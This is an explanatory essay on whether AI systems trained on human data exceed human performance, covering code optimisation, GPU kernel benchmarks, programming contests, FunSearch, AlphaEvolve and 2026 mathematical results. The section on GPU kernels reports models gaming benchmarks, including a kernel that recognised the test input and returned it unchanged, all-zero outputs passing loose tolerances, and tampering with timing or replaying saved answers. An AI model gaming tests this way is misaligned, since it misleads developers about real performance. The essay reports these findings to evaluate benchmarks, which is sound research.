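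That would not be very surprising. A contestant gets full marks for any correct program that finishes within the time limit, so most have no reason to keep improving it. The model had trained on improvements and started from a program that already worked. Very fast programs are also fairly rare in human data. *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency* (Chen, Tarlow and colleagues, 2022) studied Google's Code Jam contest and found that the median solution took more than twice as long as one at the 90th percentile.

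The factor of five is also less certain than it looks. The $n/(n+N)$ result assumes no ties, but every program needs some time to start up and read its input. On an easy problem, the best human program and the best generated one may both be close to that minimum, and then the number of attempts hardly matters. The published comparison gives only averages, so it's unclear on how many of the 41 problems the model was faster.

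A lead of 0.8% is also small enough that flaws in the tests could explain it. Shypula and colleagues read 120 of the model's optimised programs. About a third of the changes were to the algorithm, and about a quarter were to how the program handled input or output. But in ten of the 120, the speedup came from reserving less memory for arrays, and the tests may have lacked inputs large enough to make such programs fail. A few such programs among the record-breakers could account for the whole lead.

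The result also cannot be credited to human data alone, because the 40-sample run used the model trained with synthetic pairs, which were machine-written and selected by run time. These pairs raised the best-of-eight speedup by less than 2%, and the benefit shrank with more samples, but 2% is more than the margin over the human record. GPT-3.5's original training data may also have included some of the fast human solutions, since they were already public.

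The experiment is good evidence that selection can let a model match the fastest of thousands of programmers, most of whom weren't trying to set records, but weak evidence that the model surpassed them.

### Speedups that were not real

Work on GPU kernels has shown that bigger speedups are no more trustworthy if the test is faulty. These kernels are small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks on graphics chips. The usual human baseline is PyTorch, a software library that relies on routines tuned by expert engineers. In the original tests of *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, fewer than 15% of the generated kernels ran faster than PyTorch.

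By May 2026, models seemed to have overtaken PyTorch. Under the standard rules, the best of five samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran 1.43 times as fast on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with that figure.

The main problem was the baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which PyTorch uses if the programmer changes one setting. The benchmark left that setting off, so a kernel could look much faster than PyTorch just by using the circuits. On tasks that chain several operations together, correcting this alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×.

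The other problem was that the test inputs were all random numbers between zero and one. One task was to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input, returned the input unchanged, and scored a speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues added tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers.

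With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed fell to 0.88× PyTorch's, and the six other models did worse. But the averages understate the benefit of selection, because GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks. An engineer who timed both on each task and kept the faster one would end up with faster programs than PyTorch alone provides.

Other researchers have found further ways for a bad kernel to pass:

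- **Loose tolerances.** KernelBench accepts small rounding errors. For one task, the largest correct value is about 0.000004 and the permitted error is 0.0001, so a kernel that returns nothing but zeros passes, as *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out.
- **Leftover answers.** According to *Kevin* (2025), the benchmark ran PyTorch first and then gave the new kernel the same piece of memory, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result could pass.
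- **Tampering with the measurement.** In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), checks rejected 14.5% of the kernels that AI agents submitted. The most common trick, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required. Others replaced the timing function, did the work where the timer could not see it, or saved the answer during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed run.

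A search for the fastest kernel that passes is especially likely to find these flaws, because kernels that skip the work run fastest. Taking more samples doesn't necessarily produce real improvements either. In the study that reported the all-zeros flaw, taking the best of four samples tripled the rate of useful kernels but found no new speedups.

The GPU programming contest mentioned earlier is better evidence because its human entrants were competing on speed, unlike most of the programmers in Shypula and colleagues' study. Repeated rounds of sampling and training produced programs faster than the best human entry.

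### AlphaCode's million samples

In most programming contests, entrants have to find any algorithm that is correct and fast enough. The organisers check each submission against hidden tests, which are harder to exploit than a public benchmark. DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first program to compete at a level comparable with people, as Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*.

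AlphaCode learned from public code on GitHub, then from human submissions to about 13,000 contest problems. All of this data was online by July 2021, when language models had written very little code, so AlphaCode is close to a pure case of selecting from a model trained on human data. The submissions included wrong ones, which were labelled as such, and the researchers always prompted the model for a correct solution.

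For each new problem, AlphaCode went through four steps:

1. It wrote up to a million programs, with varied prompts to make them more diverse.
2. It ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%.
3. It ran the rest on extra inputs, written by a second model, and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

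Nobody knew the right outputs for the extra inputs, so the grouping was a kind of vote on how a correct program should behave.

In ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating was higher than those of 72% of recently active users, a better result than its contest rank because stronger programmers enter more often. On a separate set of problems, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to a million raised the share solved from 21.0% to 34.2%. At least one of the million samples passed the example tests for over 90% of those problems, far more than the share solved, so a program that passes the example tests is often still wrong.

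Many bad programs also pass larger test suites. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and checked one solution to each by hand. In APPS, a benchmark, 60% of the solutions were wrong. In their own dataset, 62% were wrong at first. Adding more tests reduced this to 4%, though many of the other programs were correct but too slow. The Codeforces results did not have this problem, because the website ran its own tests.

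In 2022, AlphaCode, a model trained on human code, performed as well as an average programming contestant when it could select from a million samples. Larger models gained more from each increase in sampling, so this result does not show how well a bigger model trained the same way could have performed.

### Beating the best contestants

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students five hours to solve a set of problems. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The system had the same five hours, and the official judge checked its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

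OpenAI's system needed few attempts. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that its first submission was correct for 11 problems and its ninth was correct for the hardest one. The system chose which answers to submit, and OpenAI has not published how many it considered first, so the small number of submissions is evidence of good selection as well as good generation.

Google's Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, including one that none of the 139 university teams solved in the five hours they had for the whole set. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several copies of the model proposed solutions, tested them, and improved them after seeing one another's attempts. The problem that no team solved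 was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, which made the best duct settings easy to calculate, and then searched for the right priorities. It solved the problem in less than half an hour.

The margins grew in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes an exhibition match against an OpenAI system at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. There were two problems that no person solved. The system worked for hours on the two hardest problems and failed several times before it succeeded. A year earlier, an OpenAI system had come second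 in AtCoder's other final, where competitors have ten hours to find the best solution they can.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a system selects its answers. The team ran an Nvidia model during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, before the problems became public. The model scored 535.4 out of 600, and the human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 GPUs, but it kept to the contestants' time limit and their limit of 50 submissions per problem.

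In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and the system submitted ten that differed as much as possible. The contest's judge returned a score for each part of the problem, and the system put these scores and three of the most useful programs into the next round's prompt. In the fifth and last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ran them all on inputs it had devised and submitted the ten that ranked highest. The model wrote 1,800 programs per problem in total, compared with AlphaCode's million.

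The system probably didn't win by luck, though it could have lost. In five later runs with a simpler last round, its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one was below Xu's.

Selection and feedback clearly mattered. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the model scored 304 with one sample per problem and 502 after five rounds; a gold medal required 438.3. But the model's training went beyond human data. It had already been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before Ficek and colleagues trained it on solutions written by GLM-5.2, another AI model. Google also used reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems to prepare Gemini for the ICPC. AlphaCode is much closer to a test of human data alone, and it finished in the middle of the field.

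## Has selection found mathematics that people had not?

Unlike a contest problem, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer, so a correct solution is good evidence that a model did not copy it from its training data. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, beat human records by using a language model to write programs and an exact scorer to select among them.

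### FunSearch

One of those records was in the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many strings of $n$ digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of the strings add up to a multiple of three in every position. Choosing all the strings of 0s and 1s always works, which gives $2^n$ strings, or 256 for $n = 8$. People had found larger sets, but nobody knows the maximum for $n$ above 6, and for $n = 8$ there are far too many possible sets to check.

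FunSearch doesn't write out the strings. It looks for a short program that generates them:

1. People supply a simple program that adds strings in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The only part missing is the function that sets the priorities.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first. The language model writes the next version.
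3. FunSearch runs the new version and scores it by the size of the set. It discards versions that crash, take too long or give invalid results, and stores the rest.
4. Several populations of programs develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from the best program of one that survived.

The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. It did not change during the search, so all the progress came from selecting programs and putting them back in the prompt.

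For eight digits, FunSearch found a set of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of samples at about a million. If that means a million per run, each success took about 35 million samples on average.

They also improved a lower bound on how fast the largest sets grow as the strings get longer. Growth is measured by the $n$th root of the set's size, where $n$ is the length of the strings. This is 2 for the strings of 0s and 1s and 2.18 for the new set of 512. Mathematicians had proved that the limit is between 2.2180 and 2.756, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically in four groups of three, and restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. That raised the bound to 2.2202, so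 about four-fifths of the improvement came after people understood what the program was doing.

FunSearch is unusually good evidence that selecting from a model trained on human data can beat a human record. The model it used, Codey, was modest even in 2023 and predates the widespread use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code. They describe the model as a source of varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea, which suggests that much of FunSearch's success came from selection.

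The prior still mattered. Genetic programming, an older method, changes programs at random according to rules that somebody has to design for each problem, whereas a language model has already learned what sensible changes look like. Human code also tends to be short and regular, as do the descriptions of many record-breaking mathematical objects. FunSearch found a set with 237,984 members that can be generated by a program only a few lines long. Sampling the whole set one member at a time would be hopeless, but a few lines of code may be within a model's effective support.

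Not all of FunSearch's results beat a demanding human standard. In a test with 100,000 items, a rule it found for packing items into bins as they arrive used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the popular "best fit" rule. But best fit is a simple rule of thumb, and few people would call it the limit of human ability.

### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's next system used better models and far fewer samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two.

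| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small; larger ones did not help | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro; stronger ones help |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

AlphaEvolve uses a similar cycle. Each prompt includes several earlier programs and their scores, often with advice from an expert. The model proposes specific edits, and a scorer supplied by the user runs the edited program. High-scoring programs then go into later prompts.

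AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

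When such a method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the work of multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices grows as $N^{2.792}$, compared with $N^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method. Theorists already had methods with exponents below 2.4, but these are impractical for matrices of any realistic size. AlphaEvolve has since contributed to research on these methods too. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers wrote an optimisation program that calculates a bound on the best possible exponent, then had AlphaEvolve improve the program. Each version took about five hours to run, and the researchers checked the final bound with exact fractions.

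*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried matrix multiplication for 54 sizes of matrix, matching the best known method for 38 and improving on it for 14. It did worse on the other two. On more than 50 other open problems, Novikov and colleagues report that it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched results were probably already optimal and so could not be beaten.

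Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, which is essentially best-of-n, and the results were worse than the full system's. Weaker language models also gave worse results. Both the prior and the repeated selection therefore contributed. However, the Gemini models had more training beyond human data than FunSearch's Codey, so AlphaEvolve is a less clean test of a human prior.

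### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, improved on it for several and did worse on some. The four researchers, including the leading mathematician Terence Tao, reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, so failures are easier to see than in most announcements.

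They usually asked for a program that searches for a good object instead of one that constructs it directly. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. It could try millions of candidates, so the search was far larger than the few thousand samples from the language model suggest. Credit is also harder to assign, because the prior supplied the search method but ordinary computation found the object, which the language model itself might never have written.

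Some records cost very little to set. Mathematicians knew that the best constant in one inequality was between 1.28 and 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound using a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model. The small model needed about twice as many calls as one costing 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

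A hint could make a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a small set of points in a $q \times q$ grid that met certain conditions. People already knew a set that leaves out about $q^{3/2}$ of the $q^2$ points. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only about $q \log q$, which for $q$ near 10,000 is very roughly 100,000 points instead of a million. When the researchers told it only that the better size was possible, it quickly came much closer and eventually matched the known result.

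Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. One of its new constructions, for a problem in four dimensions, was close to one in an existing paper that they had not given it. These results are in the tail in the sense that nobody had written them down, but they mostly combine standard ideas.

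### One answer to Erdős's question

The most prominent results of 2026 came from models that wrote whole proofs. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős's arrangement was a square grid. The number 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so many pairs of grid points are $\sqrt{65}$ apart, in several directions. Shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. Choosing the best number in place of 65 for each size of grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs one unit apart, where $C$ is a constant, so the exponent slowly falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for even the best arrangements. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be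 0.014.

Selection among many answers seems to have played little part in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI (2026) describes a general-purpose model without an added program for searching through proof strategies. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated its mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the explanation. The success is therefore evidence about what the trained model could do, rather than about what drawing many samples can achieve.

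The model still did a kind of search within that one answer. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read its reasoning and found that it tried a vast range of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, before settling on the one that worked. No outside judge chose among these ideas. The model learned in training to try ideas and drop the bad ones, though without access to the base model, outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

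The prior clearly supplied many of the ingredients. The proof replaces the whole-number grid with more complicated number systems, using tools that number theorists already had. Erdős's grid uses one number system and considers ever more prime numbers. The model did the reverse, keeping the primes fixed and using ever larger number systems. Sawin explains that people might have missed this because the natural first step is to try one larger number system and let the number of points grow. That gives exactly Erdős's bound, so there is no sign that changing the system could help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to find a counterexample with a related method and failed.

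Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the proof. But she adds that without the proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble that group. If she is right, the answer was within human ability, although no person had found it. The experiments of Abreu and colleagues, in which a model combined facts known to different experts, are a much simpler version of this.

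Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient hint is $k$ bits long, and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hint could try all $2^k$ possibilities. This is close to the earlier calculation of how many samples a rare answer takes. A proof that needs ten bits of hints might turn up in about a thousand tries, while one that needs 40 bits would take about a trillion.

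Gowers' first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. That hint would be worth one bit of information if people were equally likely to try to prove or disprove the conjecture, but nearly everyone believed it, so the hint is worth more. If mathematicians spent one hour in 50 trying to disprove it, a model that divided its time evenly would make 25 times as many attempts at a disproof for the same effort. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints was fairly short. He also says he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of a proof, which he thought would have needed a major new idea.

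### A map that nobody would find by chance

Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to print:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The conjecture says that a polynomial map can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. This map's determinant is always −2, but the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it can't be reversed.

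Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly, but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 across the three polynomials that make up the map.

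Tao shows that the map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic, which makes it look much less miraculous. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so there are three ways to split the cubic and the map sends three different points to the same place. As with FunSearch's programs, an answer that is too rare to find by searching lists of coefficients may be much easier to reach with the right idea. However, Tao worked this out afterwards, from explanations that others had already begun to give, so it does not show how the AI found the map.

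Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that the result could be checked but came without an explanation of why it was true. None of this shows how many attempts Fable took to find the map. The failure of brute force rules out blind selection, but it doesn't show how much Fable's knowledge of human mathematics contributed and how much its later training did.

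### Four thousand problems

Wood warns that a celebrated proof doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. OpenAI's October 2026 release gives at least some idea of the success rate. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

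The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. People selected which results to publish, but that is different from drawing thousands of answers to one problem and keeping the best. A model that makes progress on hundreds of open problems, mostly from one prompt each, must give good answers to those problems a substantial probability. This is strong evidence that some new mathematics is no longer in the tail of the trained model's distribution, but not that such mathematics was ever common in a base model's distribution.

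The number is also weak evidence about the hardest problems. A list of 4,000 problems will include some that few people have tried, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. A solution must either prove that this never happens or give an example in which it does, and the example may include a smooth outside force. In September 2026 OpenAI released such an example, with a proof that a fluid starting at rest can speed up without limit in a finite time. The proof checker Lean confirmed the proof.

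OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the search developed:

1. On 1 September, the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a version without viscosity, and proved that flows can break down even with no outside force.
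3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to others, including the group that found the solution.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". This fits Willison's estimate that the whole project's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

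Selection played a much larger role here than in the unit distance proof. The process was closer to tree search than to best-of-n, since the researchers saw which lines of work were succeeding and put more effort into them. But the model was also already well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It was still in training, and OpenAI replaced it with a newer version partway through. OpenAI has not reported what a single agent, or 10,000 agents that could not share ideas, would have achieved, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the search and how much from the model.

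*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an AI workflow that repeatedly revised its intermediate goals and solved three other problems, all long-standing. The researchers also tried the underlying system without this workflow on two of the problems, and it failed on both. Conditions differed between the runs with and without the workflow, so the workflow may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

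### How new was the Navier–Stokes proof?

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the idea of using an outside force to make fluid equations break down. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of language models. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under such a force. They had not yet published the result when OpenAI began its project.

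OpenAI acknowledges that it started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and says it later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies seeing their work before they released it, and says that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. But the two had used OpenAI's products during their research. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from that use helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Buckmaster has said that he does not know whether it did.

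Whether a model has learned from unpublished drafts matters for more than professional credit. Outsiders can't find those drafts in the literature, so a result may look further from human knowledge than it is. Even a rumour that someone has solved a famous problem can help. Similarly, AlphaEvolve did much better on the grid problem once it had the information that a better answer existed. In this case the rumour affected the people at OpenAI, who decided to spend millions of dollars on the attempt.

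The theorem itself was new. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved breakdown for the Euler equations with a force, and OpenAI recognises their priority for that result, but they had not proved it for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. People had already published the general approach of using a force, and the agents could have read about it because they had access to a stored copy of the internet. Tao reported on his blog that in November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down with no outside force.

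## Which humans does a superhuman system have to beat?

ChessFormer 1000 outplayed everyone in its training data and was still only about as good as the average player on Lichess. The Navier–Stokes proof settled a famous problem that mathematicians had left open. Someone could call either result superhuman, depending on the human baseline, which is the person, group or record that a system has to beat. Researchers use at least five kinds, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

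1. the average demonstrator
2. the best demonstrator
3. the best human output on each problem, whoever produced it
4. a group of people who vote or work together
5. experts with the same time, tools and number of attempts as the system

Suppose the haulage firm gives four delivery jobs to its three dispatchers and to a system trained on their old routes, and scores every plan out of 100.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Average |
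|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Omar | 50 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Lena | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Best single plan | 90 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| All three together | 90 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| Outside experts, equal budget | 95 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| System | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

The system beats both the average dispatcher, who scores 60, and Ruth, the best of the three, which is enough to exceed the imitation cap. But on three of the four jobs, a dispatcher wrote a better plan. The system beat everyone at the firm only on job 4, and the outside experts beat it on that job too.

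### Kasparov against the crowd

A group isn't always harder to beat than an individual. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and their side played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, though he wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

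Voting alone probably doesn't explain why the crowd did so well. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters. For Kasparov's game, the organisers allowed a day per move, recruited four young experts to recommend moves, and set up a discussion forum. One of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's suggestions and refutations into a shared analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Her 10th move, which nobody had played in any recorded game, won 53% of the vote. Some voters also used chess programs.

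A vote can only choose an answer that somebody has already thought of, so on a single problem it can't beat the best individual answer, but people who share ideas can. A model that takes a vote over its own samples is more like Karpov's opponents, and can fairly be compared with people who vote without talking. OpenAI's 10,000 agents passed ideas to one another, so the fair comparison for them would be a research community.

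### A thousand samples against one attempt

The number of attempts each side gets can decide the result. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and a person's attempts are on average one standard deviation better than a model's samples. If a perfect judge picks the best of 1,000 samples, that sample beats a single attempt by the person about 98% of the time, but beats the best of 1,000 attempts by the person less than 3% of the time. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, lists repeated attempts and other resources among the factors that affect results.

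It is also fair to compare people and AI systems at equal spending instead of equal attempts. An employer would prefer this, because a thousand samples can cost less than an hour of an expert's time. The winner may then depend on the budget. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each 1% improvement takes people very roughly $2,500 worth of labour. In preliminary runs, AI agents spent over $10,000 each, but none was better value than people beyond $3,000, and some were not better value at any budget.

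Experts' results also vary a great deal. RE-Bench reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven AI research tasks. Experts scored zero in 18% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. If attempts are independent, the best of three would match or beat the reference solution about 56% of the time, so a system that beats one expert may well lose to the best of three.

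*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with a baseline, the best expert attempt on each of eight AI research tasks, using 24 experts in all and at least two per task. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments within a fixed limit on computing and time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The model clearly beat a few experts, and a comparison at equal cost would favour it even more, but the best of 30 experts per task would be much harder to beat.

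### How good are published human baselines?

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 305 papers without one and 146 with one. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people who took the test. Only one report gave a time limit for the people tested.

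Kang and colleagues then showed how much testing conditions matter. They put 960 image questions to 153 people and 20 models. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them. People could score even higher if they were able to zoom in, but they saw each image at a fixed size. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, they got at most 60.6%, while the published human score is 98.95%.

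Earlier claims of superhuman performance on language tasks had similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. On most of the tasks, the systems answered the full test set, but people answered only 100 questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, but the human score, based on 100 questions, has a margin of error of about six points.

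Low pay and errors in the official answers also lowered the human scores. Workers on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. In another case, according to the passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader is marked wrong on such a question, while a system can learn the quirks of the answer key from its training examples.

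These human scores often came from several people's combined answers. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote among several workers, but one used the average of individual scores. If five people are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97% of the time, so the choice of method can change the human score by more than the gap between the system and the people. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better.

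Newer baselines also have these problems. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. Another reporting standard, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), also asks how researchers made the conditions comparable for people and models.

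*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, giving both the same instructions and tools. This baseline suits a study of whether a system has the full range of ordinary abilities, but it would be far too easy for Go or research mathematics, where most adults would score close to zero.

### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

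In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20. A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human help and sent its model's solutions to the organisers for marking.

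The two systems easily beat the average contestant and tied with the best. They couldn't have done better, because seven people had already earned perfect scores. The contest can therefore show that a system has matched the best contestants, but not that it has surpassed them. It also doesn't compare the systems with adult mathematicians, and a score of 42 could come from one draft per problem or from thousands.

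### Paid freelance work

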